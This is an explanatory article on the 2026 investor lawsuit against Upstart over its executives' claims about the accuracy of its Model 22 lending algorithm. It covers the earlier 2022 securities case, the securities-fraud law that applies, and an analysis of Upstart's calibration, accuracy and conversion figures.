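# The 2026 investor lawsuit over Upstart's claims about its AI lending model

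## How Upstart makes money and what a securities fraud suit must prove

On 7 April 2026 an investor, Anthony Dunn, sued Upstart Holdings, a California company that runs an online lending marketplace, and four of its executives in the federal court for the Northern District of California. In the proposed class action, Dunn asks to represent everyone who bought Upstart securities between 14 May and 4 November 2025, the class period. Upstart's underwriting model is software that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay and so determines approval, loan size and interest rate. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) alleges that the defendants overstated the accuracy of Model 22, the version launched in early May 2025, and hid its tendency to overreact to bad economic signals. The four executives are Dave Girouard, then chief executive; Sanjay Datta,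 chief financial officer; Paul Gu, then chief technology officer and chief executive since May 2026; and Chantal Rapport, then chief marketing officer.

Upstart's lending model was allegedly too conservative. This is an unusual fault for a lending business, where trouble generally comes from loans that borrowers fail to repay. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the legal liability of company directors and officers, expressed some surprise at it. An overly conservative model can be a problem for Upstart because of how the company earns its revenue.

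### From rate request to fee

A loan on the marketplace begins when someone asks for a rate, usually on Upstart's website. The software checks the applicant's information, estimates the risk and returns either an offer or a refusal. This mostly happens without staff. In the first half of 2026, 91% of loans needed no human intervention by Upstart, according to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), an amended quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. If the applicant accepts the offer, a bank or credit union makes the loan, within limits it has chosen beforehand. (Upstart itself originates some home equity lines of credit.)

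The bank or credit union either keeps the loan or sells it to Upstart after holding it for at least a few days. Upstart passes most of the loans it buys straight on to institutional investors. Institutional investors provided 61% of the money lent through the marketplace in the first half of 2026, banks and credit unions provided 31%, and Upstart provided 8% from its own balance sheet.

Upstart earns most of its revenue from fees rather than from interest on loans it holds. When a bank or credit union makes a loan, it pays Upstart a platform fee for using its software, plus a referral fee if the borrower came through Upstart's website. Whoever holds the loan then pays Upstart a monthly servicing fee, set as a percentage of the outstanding balance. These three charges make up nearly all of Upstart's revenue from fees. Upstart (2025) reported $259 million in revenue from fees for the third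 quarter of 2025, out of total revenue of $277 million. Platform and referral fees accounted for $217 million.

Most of Upstart's revenue depends on new loans being made. It earns no fee when an applicant is refused or turns down an offer because the rate is too high. When a bank that lends its own money becomes stricter, it gives up some interest but also has fewer loan losses, which may more than make up the difference. Upstart loses the fee at once, while most of the benefit of fewer losses goes to the banks and investors that hold the loans. An overcautious model can therefore cut Upstart's revenue even in a quarter when every borrower pays on time. A model that is too lenient hurts the company more slowly, because investors who lose money on its loans can stop buying them.

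Upstart's fee revenue depends on its conversion rate, the share of people asking for a rate who end up taking a loan. If 100,000 people ask, Upstart arranges 23,900 loans at a conversion rate of 23.9% and 20,600 at 20.6%. That drop of 3.3 percentage points reduces the number of loans by about 14%. If the average loan and the fee per dollar lent stay the same, platform and referral fees also fall by about 14%. Servicing fees fall less because they come largely from loans made in earlier months. Costs do not fall in proportion to loans, since an advertisement costs the same whether or not the person who sees it borrows.

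Those two percentages are the rates Upstart originally reported for the second and third quarters of 2025. Applications grew fast enough that the number of loans still rose, from about 373,000 to 428,000. In the third quarter, Upstart began to include requests for home loans in the denominator but did not adjust the earlier rate. It estimated the effect at less than half a percentage point, so a small part of the 3.3-point drop may come from the change in counting. In the fourth quarter, the company changed the definition again and recalculated past figures. It now gives 21.0% for the second quarter of 2025 instead of 23.9%, so rates under the old and new definitions are not comparable.

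### Ranking borrowers and getting the level right

An underwriting model can be good at risk separation but poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Risk separation is how well the model distinguishes borrowers who will repay from those who will not. Calibration means adjusting the model so that the overall default rate it predicts matches the actual rate.

An invented example shows the difference. A model sorts 2,000 borrowers into two equal groups and predicts 40 defaults in the safer group (4%) and 120 in the riskier one (12%), or 160 in all. Then the economy weakens, and 50 people in the safer group and 150 in the riskier one default. The model ranked the groups correctly, and the riskier group still defaulted three times as often. But there were 200 defaults instead of 160, so anyone who funded the loans at interest rates based on the prediction earned less than planned.

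Something like this happened to Upstart's loans in 2022. Gu recalled on the company's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, that every type of borrower was doing better than expected in mid-2021, and that almost every borrower was doing worse a year later. A shift that affects nearly all borrowers in the same direction can make every predicted default rate wrong while leaving the ranking of borrowers by risk much the same.

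Now suppose the model overcorrects, adding 50% to predicted defaults when the weaker economy adds only 25%. It predicts default rates of 6% for the safer group and 18% for the riskier one, or 240 defaults in all, when only 200 will occur. The ranking is still perfect and no lender loses money. But a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 16% turns away the whole riskier group, whose true risk of 15% would have qualified, and people in the safer group are offered higher interest rates than their risk justifies. The mistake is also slow to show up in the loan data, because loans take time to outperform the predictions and people who never got a loan leave no repayment record.

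The complaint attributes the alleged overreaction to Model 22's "risk-separation processes", but by the definitions above, overreacting to the state of the overall economy is mainly a calibration error. A claim that a model ranks borrowers more accurately could be true even if the model misjudged the general level of defaults.

Upstart describes that general level with the Upstart Macro Index (UMI), its estimate of how much the economy is raising or lowering defaults among its borrowers. A reading of 1.0 means defaults are in line with the long-run average, while 1.25 means the economy is raising them by 25% and 0.75 means it is lowering them by 25%. The reading of 3 November 2026 was 1.53. That July, Upstart (2026) said the index had peaked at 1.68 in January 2024 and had stayed above 1.0 since February 2022.

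It is hard to separate the effect of the economy from the effect of a change in who is borrowing. Upstart's model uses thousands of facts about the borrower and the loan, along with the calendar date. Comparing its predictions for different dates, with the borrower and loan details held fixed, gives an estimate of how much risk comes from economic conditions rather than the borrower. The model also tracks each loan month by month through the stages of lateness, so a rise in missed payments can affect the estimate before defaults occur. Upstart says defaults come three to five months after a borrower first falls behind.

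A high UMI does not mean that Upstart's loans are losing money, because Upstart says it regularly recalibrates its models so that interest rates and approvals on new loans account for the added risk. Loan holders are hurt when the index rises after a loan is made, because the loan's price did not account for the rise. Upstart's fees depend more on the level of risk the model currently assumes, since an increase makes new loans more expensive and harder to get whether or not the economy has worsened. The estimate can also be wrong. It is based on Upstart's own personal loans, a limited sample of American borrowers, so some of the monthly movement may be noise. The published index is also a simplified version of the methods in the underwriting models, so readers cannot use it to work out exactly how the models affected approvals.

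### The elements of the claim

Dunn sues under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which prohibits deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and under Rule 10b-5, the SEC rule that puts the prohibition into effect. Investors who bring such a claim must prove six things:

1. A material misstatement or omission: the defendant said something false, or left out a fact and so made a statement misleading, on a point that a reasonable investor would have thought important.
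2. Scienter: the defendant intended to deceive, or was deliberately reckless about whether the statement would mislead.
3. A connection with a purchase or sale: the deception had to do with trading in the company's securities.
4. Reliance: the investor traded because of the deception, directly or through its effect on the market price.
5. Economic loss: the investor lost money.
6. Loss causation: the facts that the deception concealed, and not some unrelated event, caused that loss.

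Investors must prove all six elements to win. A bad forecast or a disappointing product is not fraud by itself. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission cannot support a claim under the part of the rule that covers misleading statements. Investors must point to a statement that the omitted fact made misleading. Courts also disregard puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "Our technology is exciting" is puffery, but a stated conversion rate is not, because it can be checked.

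Reliance would be hard for a class to prove if each of perhaps thousands of buyers had to show which statement they had read. The Supreme Court removed most of that difficulty in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). In an efficient market the share price reflects public information, including false information, so a court may presume that anyone who bought at the market price relied on the company's statements. Defendants can rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the statements did not affect the price. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* invokes the presumption, citing Upstart's Nasdaq listing, trading volume and analyst coverage. As a fallback, it also invokes *Affiliated Ute* (1972), which lets courts presume reliance when a case is mainly about facts the defendants left out.

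The second count, under Section 20(a) of the same Act, is against only the four executives. That section makes a person who controls a violator liable along with the violator, unless the person acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. An executive who had power over the company's conduct can therefore be liable without having personally made the statement at issue. This count depends on the first and fails if nobody violated Section 10(b).

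### How such a case proceeds

Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act in 1995, over President Clinton's veto, because it thought too many lawyers sued whenever a share price dropped and then used the cost of litigation to pressure companies into settling. The Act changes the order of an ordinary lawsuit and makes the early part much harder for investors.

The first complaint mostly serves to open the case. Within 20 days of filing it, the plaintiff must publish a notice to other investors, who then have 60 days to apply to lead the case. The judge normally appoints the applicant with the largest financial loss as lead plaintiff, on the theory that an investor with a lot at stake will supervise the lawyers. The deadline to apply in Dunn's case was 8 June 2026, according to Barchart's *Deadline Alert* (2026), a notice from a law firm seeking clients. The lead plaintiff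 chooses the lawyers, subject to the judge's approval, and usually files a longer complaint that replaces the original.

Defendants nearly always respond with a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the complaint would still fail. The Act requires more detail than an ordinary civil suit does. The complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and give facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the inference of fraud must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. A company is also not liable for a forward-looking statement, such as a forecast, if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and included meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot show that the speaker knew it was false.

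While the motion is pending, the Act halts discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A judge can allow only specific requests, and only to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. Investors must therefore plead facts about what executives knew before they can see the executives' emails or the company's internal reports on its model. The complaint against Upstart is based on public filings, press releases, analysts' reports and conference calls, and it alleges that the evidence of knowledge is "peculiarly within Defendants' knowledge and control". That may well be true, but a judge cannot let a complaint proceed in the hope that discovery will supply the missing facts.

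If some of the claims survive the motion to dismiss, discovery opens and the investors ask the judge to certify the class, which lets the named plaintiffs act for everyone in it. Either side may then seek judgment without a trial. Few of these cases reach a jury, and most that get past the motion to dismiss settle. The process can take years. For example, in an earlier investor suit against Upstart, which began in July 2022, the judge took seven months to rule on the first motions to dismiss and did not certify the class until March 2025, according to Upstart.

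## The first investor suit over Upstart's model, from 2022 onward

Before Dunn sued, other investors had sued Upstart over how its model handles the economy. Their case began in May 2022 and was still pending in early 2026. Girouard, Datta and Gu are defendants in both cases. The earlier plaintiffs made almost the opposite allegation to Dunn's. They said that the model took too little account of a worsening economy and that executives had told investors otherwise.

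### Upstart's loans and share price in 2021 and 2022

Upstart went public in December 2020 at $20 a share. Conditions were good for lenders because government pandemic relief payments helped borrowers keep up with their debts, and near-zero interest rates led investors to look for higher returns. By 15 October 2021 the shares had reached $401.49, according to the *Consolidated Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (OConnor and Chung, 2024). William OConnor and Kimberly Chung are shareholders suing Upstart's directors, so their interpretation of events is partisan, but most of their figures are share prices or numbers that Upstart announced.

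Both conditions had reversed by the spring of 2022. The relief payments had ended, and in March the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. These changes hurt Upstart's loans in different ways. Suppose a borrower pays 20% interest and the model predicts that defaults will cost the lender 8% a year, leaving a return of 12%. An investor who earns almost nothing on government bonds may accept 12%. Once bonds pay 4%, the same investor may want 15% and refuse the loan, even if the model has predicted defaults perfectly. If defaults run 25% higher than predicted, they cost 10% instead of 8%, and anyone who already holds the loan earns only 10%. Upstart can win investors back by charging borrowers more, but then fewer people accept its offers and the conversion rate falls.

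On 9 May 2022 Upstart announced that it held about $604 million of loans and related securities on its balance sheet, up from $261 million a quarter earlier. It had previously used its balance sheet almost entirely to develop and test new kinds of loan, but was now also using it as "a market-clearing mechanism" to keep up lending volume on its marketplace. Upstart also reported rising defaults on loans made in the second half of 2021. It said higher interest rates and more missed payments were pushing down conversion, and it cut its 2022 revenue guidance by $150 million. The share price fell 56% in a day, from $77.13 to $33.61. The company's convertible notes, a form of debt that holders can exchange for shares, lost about 18%, according to a notice from the law firm Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann (2022).

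On 7 July Upstart warned that second-quarter revenue would be about $228 million, down from its forecast of $295 million to $305 million. Girouard blamed the shortfall about equally on reduced funding from lenders and investors who were worried about the economy, and on revenue Upstart had given up by selling loans from its balance sheet while interest rates were rising. The shares fell another 20%. In November Upstart reported third-quarter revenue of $157 million, 31% less than a year earlier. The next day the shares closed at $17.06, about 96% below their peak.

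That November, Datta said loans made through Upstart were losing 25% more than the company had modelled. OConnor and Chung treat this as close to an admission that the model had failed in exactly the conditions it was supposed to handle. Datta was certainly admitting a calibration error, but the higher losses are much weaker evidence about how well the model separated riskier borrowers from safer ones. A better default forecast would not have prevented all of the damage in 2022, because some investors would have withdrawn anyway once they could earn more elsewhere.

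### The allegations and the move to Ohio

The first investor sued on 13 May 2022, four days after Upstart reported its first-quarter results, in the same California federal district where Dunn sued in 2026. The case, *Ward v. Upstart*, covered people who bought Upstart securities between 18 March 2021 and 9 May 2022, according to *Investor Notice* (2022), in which the law firm Robbins Geller Rudman & Dowd sought clients.

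According to a summary by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, a database of such suits, the plaintiff alleged that Upstart's model could not adequately account for macroeconomic factors such as interest rates, which affect the price at which investors will fund a loan. The plaintiff claimed that the conversion rate suffered as a result, making it reasonably likely that Upstart would have to fund loans itself. Because executives had disclosed none of this, the plaintiff argued, their positive statements about the business misled investors. In this summary, the allegations concern the cost of money more than defaults.

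The California plaintiff dropped the case on 26 July 2022. No judge transferred it to Ohio, but another investor, Kevin Crain, filed a new suit the same day in the Southern District of Ohio, where Upstart has its largest office. *Crain v. Upstart* later became *In re Upstart Holdings Securities Litigation*, and Chief Judge Algenon Marbley presides over it.

The court appointed a lead plaintiff on 16 August 2022, and that plaintiff filed a longer complaint on 5 December, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note on legal disputes in the annual report that Upstart filed with the SEC on 10 February 2026. The original defendants were Upstart, Girouard and Datta. The longer complaint added Gu and Anna Counselman, another co-founder, along with the hedge fund manager Third Point, its chief executive Daniel Loeb, its venture capital arm and the head of that arm, who had sat on Upstart's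 board.

The longer complaint also included an insider trading claim under Section 20A of the Securities Exchange Act. That section lets investors sue a person who traded at about the same time as they did and had important information that the public lacked. The defendants filed motions to dismiss on 24 February 2023.

### Which statements could support a claim

On 29 September 2023 Marbley granted the Upstart defendants' motion in part and denied it in part. He ruled that some statements could amount to fraud if the investors proved the facts they alleged, but he did not find that anyone had lied.

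Some of what Upstart's executives had said was puffery, meaning praise too vague to measure. They had called the model's abilities "magical" and said it would "shine" in risky times. Marbley held that such remarks were only optimism, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2023), a legal news report on the ruling.

He let the suit proceed on two groups of statements, which OConnor and Chung quote from page 48 of the opinion. The first group was made up of specific, verifiable claims that Upstart's model was better than traditional models based on FICO, the most widely used American credit score. These included the claim that Upstart's model could approve more loans at lower rates. The second group concerned the model's ability to adapt to "quickly changing macroeconomic conditions" and its supposed insensitivity to interest rates.

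Someone could test a claim of more approvals at lower rates by running both kinds of model on the same applicants, but the comparison has to hold losses equal. Any lender can approve more people by tolerating more defaults, and a model that underestimates defaults will approve more people at lower rates by mistake. In the invented example above, a model that expects losses of 8% will offer a cheaper loan than one that correctly expects 10%, and the cheaper offer will look like the result of a better model until borrowers default. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that the approval figures, even if accurate, rested on bad predictions and didn't show that the model was better.

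The evidence from 2022 seems stronger against Upstart's claims that its model adapted to the economy than against its claims that the model was better than traditional ones. If losses ran 25% above the model's predictions after conditions changed, the model had not adapted enough, at least for loans it had already priced. But it could still have been better than a FICO-based model, which might have missed by as much or more. To prove the superiority claims false, the investors would need data on how accurate traditional lenders' predictions were over the same months.

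### How the judge reasoned about knowledge

The investors also had to plead facts that supported a strong inference of scienter. Marbley found that they had, for reasons that OConnor and Chung quote. He cited "suspiciously timed insider sales" and the defendants' disregard for the most current factual information. He added that the statements concerned the core of Upstart's business model and that executives had meant them to reassure investors. Together these points favoured an inference of "actual knowledge", the stricter standard that the 1995 Act requires only for forecasts.

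Several of these points come from a list that federal courts in Ohio have used since the regional appeals court decided *Helwig v. Vencor* in 2001. The list includes suspiciously timed insider sales and disregard of the latest facts. No single item is decisive, and the judge weighs them together under the *Tellabs* test.

OConnor and Chung report that Girouard sold more than $207 million of shares and Gu more than $143 million between August 2021 and March 2022, and that Counselman sold more than $122 million on a single day in August 2021, all before the May 2022 announcement. The sales also have an ordinary explanation, since founders of newly listed companies often sell when the price has risen steeply, and Upstart's had risen tenfold or more. Counselman sold two months before the peak, which is odd timing for someone who knew bad news was coming, though that news was still nine months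 off and the price was already very high. At the pleading stage, the investors only needed to show that fraud was at least as likely as the ordinary explanation, but at trial they would have to show that it was more likely.

Upstart sells little besides its model's predictions, so its founders would be expected to know how this core part of the business was doing. But they could be familiar with the model without having seen a particular warning. The argument is strongest when plaintiffs can also show that fresh data contradicted what executives were saying, and Marbley also cited disregard of current facts.

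Upstart asked Marbley on 7 November 2023 to reconsider. He refused on 5 August 2024.

### Why Third Point got out, and how it came back

In the same September 2023 ruling, Marbley dismissed every claim against Third Point and Loeb. Third Point, an early investor, had owned about 20% of Upstart, and the plaintiffs alleged that it sold its stake before the truth about the model emerged. Mundiya, Hussein and colleagues (2023) describe the reasoning and cite the opinion in *A Win for Investment Funds and Sponsors*. They are partners and associates at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, which defended Third Point, and they present the decision as a victory for their client.

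Third Point had not said anything to Upstart's investors, which made the plaintiffs' case against it difficult. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Janus* (2011), only the person who "makes" a statement, meaning the person with ultimate authority over its content, can be directly liable for it. A Third Point employee sat on Upstart's board and approved its SEC filings. Marbley would not presume that this director was acting on his employer's orders, because directors owe their duty to the company whose board they serve on.

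The plaintiffs also argued that Third Point had joined a wider scheme to deceive, citing its business dealings with Upstart, its role on the board and its help in raising money from investors. Marbley held that this amounted at most to aiding someone else's fraud. The Supreme Court does not let private investors sue over that, though the SEC can.

Section 20(a) also makes anyone who controls a violator liable, but the claim that Third Point controlled Upstart failed. Third Point held 20% of the shares and had a seat on the board. Marbley noted that a stake of that size "rarely" suffices and that Third Point could appoint only one of eight directors. It had taken a substantial part in Upstart's affairs but had not supervised daily operations. The insider trading claim failed too, because Section 20A requires an underlying violation of securities law and the plaintiffs had not adequately pleaded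 one by Third Point.

None of this depended on whether the model worked, but it removed a potentially rich defendant from a case in which, according to Mundiya and colleagues, the plaintiffs were seeking more than $2.2 billion.

On 6 December 2024 the plaintiffs asked to file a new complaint, and Marbley allowed it on 29 September 2025, two years after the dismissal. The new complaint restored Third Point, Loeb and the venture capital arm as defendants. Allowing it did not reverse the earlier ruling, because a judge can allow an amendment without deciding that the new claims are sound. Third Point and its co-defendants moved to dismiss again on 14 November 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their opposition on 8 January 2026. In its February 2026 filing, Upstart reported no decision on that motion, no settlement and no trial date.

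### The certified class and the derivative suits

The claims against Upstart and its executives had meanwhile moved ahead. On 27 March 2025 Marbley certified the class, which allowed the lead plaintiff, the German fund manager Universal-Investment, and two individual investors, Crain and Kathy Brooks, to act for all of its members. Certification means that the result of a trial, whether the defendant wins or loses, applies to every class member who has not opted out, rather than only to the named investors. It does not make the allegations any more likely to be true.

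Upstart says that the remaining claims are without merit and that it cannot estimate its possible loss. At the end of 2025, it had set aside only immaterial amounts for all its legal proceedings. Those amounts are weak evidence about the strength of the case, because accounting rules require a company to record a loss only when it is probable and can be estimated.

Shareholders have also filed seven derivative suits, in which they sue directors and executives on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Two were in federal court in Ohio, two in federal court in Delaware and three in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The plaintiffs rely on much the same facts as the class action. Bloomberg Law's *Upstart Board, Third Point Accused of Billions in Insider Sales* (2023) reported that the plaintiff in one Chancery case accused Upstart's leaders and Third Point of $2.7 billion in insider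 sales. The courts have put these suits on hold while the class action continues.

### Too little reaction, then too much

The investors in the first case say that Upstart's model responded too little to the economy, while Dunn says in the second case that it responded too much. Both allegations of miscalibration can be true, because they concern different versions of the model about four years apart.

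The errors also affected Upstart's revenue in different ways. Loans from the second half of 2021 went bad over the following months, funders grew wary, and by the summer of 2022 Upstart was short of money to lend. The damage was severe but took several quarters to develop. An overcautious model hurts revenue sooner. The market's reaction was milder in 2025, when the shares fell about 10% after the November results, according to The D&O Diary, compared with 56% in May 2022.

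This difference limits how much Dunn can rely on the earlier case. Marbley let investors sue over statements that the model could adapt quickly to a changing economy. Those statements were false on the first plaintiffs' account of 2022, but they would be literally true on Dunn's account of 2025, since a model that overreacts does respond quickly. Dunn would have to make the further, reasonable argument that investors take "adapts" to mean "adapts by about the right amount". Marbley's ruling also does not bind a judge in California, although his distinction between vague praise and checkable claims is standard.

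Upstart may have built the later model to correct the earlier failure and overshot. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. After 2022 the company developed a model that responds fast to economic signals, and in November 2025 it acknowledged that it had "knowingly" made its calibration more conservative, as The D&O Diary recounts. Upstart's incentives fit too. The people who fund its loans had lost confidence in 2022, and losing a few percentage points of conversion might have seemed minor compared with letting that happen again.

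But the link to 2022 is an inference from the order of events and from those incentives, and a model can become cautious for other reasons. Repayment records from 2022 show early signs of trouble followed by widespread defaults, so a machine-learning model trained on them may give such signs more weight without anyone having decided that it should. Upstart also forecast, in its report for the second quarter of 2026, that most personal loans made between April 2023 and March 2024, and again in the last three months of 2024, would earn less than their target returns. If some of that shortfall was already visible in early 2025, it was a reason for caution unrelated to 2022.

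If the inference is right, it could help either side in Dunn's case. Upstart could say that any sensible lender would have leaned towards caution after 2022, which makes an innocent explanation of the model's settings more plausible. Dunn could answer that executives who had faced one lawsuit over the model's response to the economy had good reason to watch that response closely and to be careful about what they told investors.

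## What Upstart told investors about Model 22, May to August 2025

By the spring of 2025, Upstart's executives were telling investors that the model coped much better with a changing economy than it had in 2022. On the first-quarter results call on 6 May, eight days before the class period begins, Girouard said that Upstart's ability to adapt to economic conditions was "miles better than it was just a couple of years ago" (Upstart, *Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

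### AI Day

On 14 May Upstart held its first investor day, which it called AI Day, in New York. In that day's press release, Upstart (2025) said that proprietary loss functions, embeddings and dynamic macro modelling gave it "more accurate underwriting and faster approvals than traditional lenders". The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* quotes "[m]odel accuracy drives more approvals" from the slides. Model 22 had launched about a week earlier, but the release does not name it.

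A loss function is the formula used to score a model's mistakes during training, and training adjusts the model to make that score as low as possible. The formula affects which mistakes the model avoids. If a missed default adds more to the score than a needless refusal, for example, training will produce a more cautious model. Upstart did not describe its formulas in the release, so investors could not tell whether they would make the model more cautious.

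An embedding turns a category, such as the name of a credit card, into a list of numbers, and categories linked to similar behaviour get similar lists. On the May call, Girouard gave the example of two borrowers, one with an American Express card and the other with a Chase Sapphire. An ordinary model treats the two cards as unrelated labels, but with embeddings, repayment records for holders of one card can improve predictions for holders of the other. Upstart had already added embeddings to its personal loan model, and Girouard called their use in underwriting "entirely novel".

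Dynamic macro modelling matters most to the lawsuit. American Banker's *Three takeaways from Upstart's first investor day* quotes Gu telling the audience that Upstart was giving its models the ability to "in real time, respond to macro changes". With this method, which Gu called "time as a feature", the model can combine the date with any other fact about the borrower or the loan.

If government agencies start laying people off, a simple adjustment for the economy would raise every borrower's predicted risk by the same percentage. A model that combines the date with the borrower's employer can raise it only for government workers. Unlike a uniform increase, this changes the ranking of borrowers, so it affects risk separation as well as calibration. If Model 22 overreacted to bad news about particular groups, it made both kinds of error, and the complaint's reference to "risk-separation processes"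 would be more accurate than it first appears.

Gu also said that Upstart could now test how its current systems would have performed "back when this all played out", in the earlier downturn. Such a test is useful, but it favors the new systems because their designers already knew what had happened. A model that does well on 2022 data has shown that it can react strongly when it should. Its designers would also need to test it on milder or misleading signals to find out whether it overreacts.

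### Claims about speed

At a Bank of America conference in June, Upstart executives again emphasized speed, saying that the company's model could now adjust to an economic shock within two quarters, down from eight, according to Quartr's *Upstart (UPST) Bank of America Global Technology Conference 2025 summary* (2025).

Girouard gave a fuller account between the May and August results, in the Sherwood News interview *Upstart Holdings CEO Dave Girouard on the rise of the AI lender*. He said Upstart had concentrated on risk separation before 2022, but on calibration "we were just slow". Part of the reason was an agreement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, under which Upstart waited for approval of each new model. Upstart sometimes went six months without releasing one, and in 2022 it asked to end the agreement. Since then, he said, Upstart had made the model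 adapt much faster when loans to any group, such as government workers or Texas residents, began to deteriorate. He said the best tool was one that "reacts very precisely and very quickly", although "you can't be perfect".

Making a model react faster to the economy tends to make it less precise. As a simplification, suppose one model estimates economic conditions from the average of the last eight quarters of payments and another from the last two. If lending is steady, the second has a quarter as much data. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the second estimate is about twice as noisy. It will detect a real downturn sooner but will also signal more false ones. Upstart could reduce the problem with better data or earlier signs of trouble, but a faster model still needs some protection against false alarms. The problem is worse for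 narrow groups, such as borrowers in Texas, because they provide far less data than the whole country.

### How Model 22 differed from earlier versions

When Upstart reported its second-quarter results on 5 August, its executives began crediting Model 22 by name. In Upstart's *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Gu said that earlier versions had used neural networks only in the "base layer", while Model 22 used them "at every level of the model architecture".

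A neural network is a large set of simple calculations with weights that training adjusts until the results fit past data. In a layered model, the first level typically works on the raw information and later levels combine its results. If a later level uses a simple formula, it can miss cases in which two warning signs together signal much more risk than either does alone. A neural network can learn such combinations from the data, but it makes the model bigger, harder to explain and more demanding of computing power. Gu said that engineering work to support the larger models had also cut up to 17 seconds from the time it took to price a loan.

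Reggie Smith, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked what sort of people Model 22 approved that earlier versions would have refused. Gu replied that there was no simple answer, such as more borrowers with high credit scores or low incomes, according to AllMind AI's transcript, *UPST Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He said the model found "many, many small subtle relationships in the data" and approved a few borrowers from many different groups. That is a plausible description of a neural network, but it left investors with no particular group of borrowers to watch if the model started to go wrong.

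Gu said the underwriting model had 91 million "borrower repayment events" to learn from at the end of June, up from 86 million three months earlier. The AI Day release had already given a figure of "over 90 million datapoints" in mid-May, which may have used a broader count. That much data is useful for learning how borrowers differ from one another, but much less so for learning how the economy affects them, because all the payments due in a given month are made under the same economic conditions. Upstart was founded in 2012, so its own records cover only a few changes in those conditions.

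### What the accuracy figures measure

Gu said Model 22 had raised Upstart's advantage in "separation accuracy" over a benchmark "textbook credit model" by 17 percentage points, to 171.2%. He said this was equivalent to reducing the remaining inaccuracy to 87.5%, on a scale where 0% would mean getting every credit decision right.

Gu explained the scale more fully at a conference in June 2026, which helps explain how a model can be 171.2% better than a benchmark and still have 87.5% of the inaccuracy left. Asuncion (2026) reported his remarks for an investment website in *Upstart Stock Jumped 15% This Month*. The measure compares the cash flows a model expects from loans with what the loans pay. A random model scores 100% error, traditional models score about 95%, and Upstart's model had by then reached 86%.

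The August 2025 figures fit this scale. If Model 22 left 87.5% of the error, it had removed 12.5%. For that to be 171.2% more than the textbook model removed, the textbook model must have removed about 4.6%, leaving 95.4%. The same arithmetic gives an estimate for the version before Model 22:

| Model | Error remaining | Error removed | Advantage over textbook model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | 100% | 0% | |
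| Textbook credit model | about 95.4% | about 4.6% | |
| Upstart's model before Model 22 | about 88.3% | about 11.7% | about 154% |
| Model 22 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 171.2% |

So the 17-point gain means the remaining error fell by about 0.8 percentage points. (On the call, Gu described the textbook model as the starting point of the scale. If that means the textbook model scores 100%, the fall is about 1.2 points.) Both ways of stating the gain can be correct, and a small improvement can be valuable in lending, where much of what decides whether someone repays can't be predicted when the loan is made. But 171.2% sounds like far more certainty than Upstart had.

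The size of the advantage also depends on the benchmark. For an earlier study of access to credit, Upstart (2024) built a "traditional" model with seven inputs, including FICO score, monthly income and debt-to-income ratio. The textbook model may be different, but if it is similarly simple, beating it is weak evidence of an advantage over competitors with more complex models. Investors also could not easily compare 171.2% with other lenders' figures. *Performance Metrics and Model Evaluation*, an online text on credit models, explains a common measure of ranking, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. Gu did not give that probability on the call.

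The figures are least informative about calibration. Upstart presented them as measures of separation, and some comparisons of separation deliberately remove differences in the overall level of risk. Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* (2025), the next edition of its access study, adjusted the traditional model's predictions to match the overall level of risk in Upstart's own model. If the accuracy measure works in a similar way, a model could overestimate everyone's risk without affecting its score.

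Gu later described a comparison of expected with actual cash flows, which suggests that calibration errors might count to some extent. Even then, they could have little effect on the score. One common way to score a model, though not necessarily Upstart's, is to square the gap between each prediction and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) and add up the results. If 10 of 100 loans default, a model that predicts a 10% risk for every borrower has a total error of 9.00. A model that predicts 12% for everyone overestimates defaults by a fifth, but its total error is 9.04, less than half a percent worse. An overestimate of that size could still lose Upstart many loans.

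By 5 August, Model 22 had been in use for about three months, and the loans approved using it had little repayment history. An accuracy figure based on actual cash flows therefore had to come mostly or entirely from older loans, so it could not show how well Model 22 was assessing economic conditions that summer.

### Conversion, volume and costs

The business figures were easier to check. In its results release, Upstart (2025) reported second-quarter lending of $2.82 billion, up 154% from a year earlier, and a 159% rise in the number of loans. Girouard said on the call that growth had come mainly from model improvements, which had helped raise the conversion rate from 19% in the first quarter to 24% in the second. He said these gains "came first and foremost from Model 22".

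Based on the reported figures, about 1.27 million people asked for a rate in the first quarter and 1.56 million in the second. The number of loans rose 55% between the two quarters because requests rose by about 23% and conversion by about 26%. Conversion therefore accounted for roughly half of the growth. Model 22's contribution to that half is harder to determine, because the model was in use for only about eight weeks of the second quarter and Upstart was making other changes at the same time.

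Model 22 can explain only a small part of the 154% annual rise, because lending in the first quarter, before the launch, was already 89% higher than a year earlier. In its quarterly report to the SEC, the Form 10-Q filed on 5 August, Upstart attributed the growth mainly to model improvements "which resulted in an increase in the number of qualified borrowers". The complaint quotes this passage but inserts "inter alia" (among other things) before "model improvements" and omits words after it, so the filing evidently gave other causes.

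The mix of loans was also changing. The average loan size fell 15% from the previous quarter, to about $7,570. Datta said model improvements had led to more approvals of small loans, while Girouard pointed to the rapid growth of Upstart's small-dollar product. These explanations are compatible, and they mean some of the increase in conversion may have come from offering people smaller loans rather than from better judgments about the same loans.

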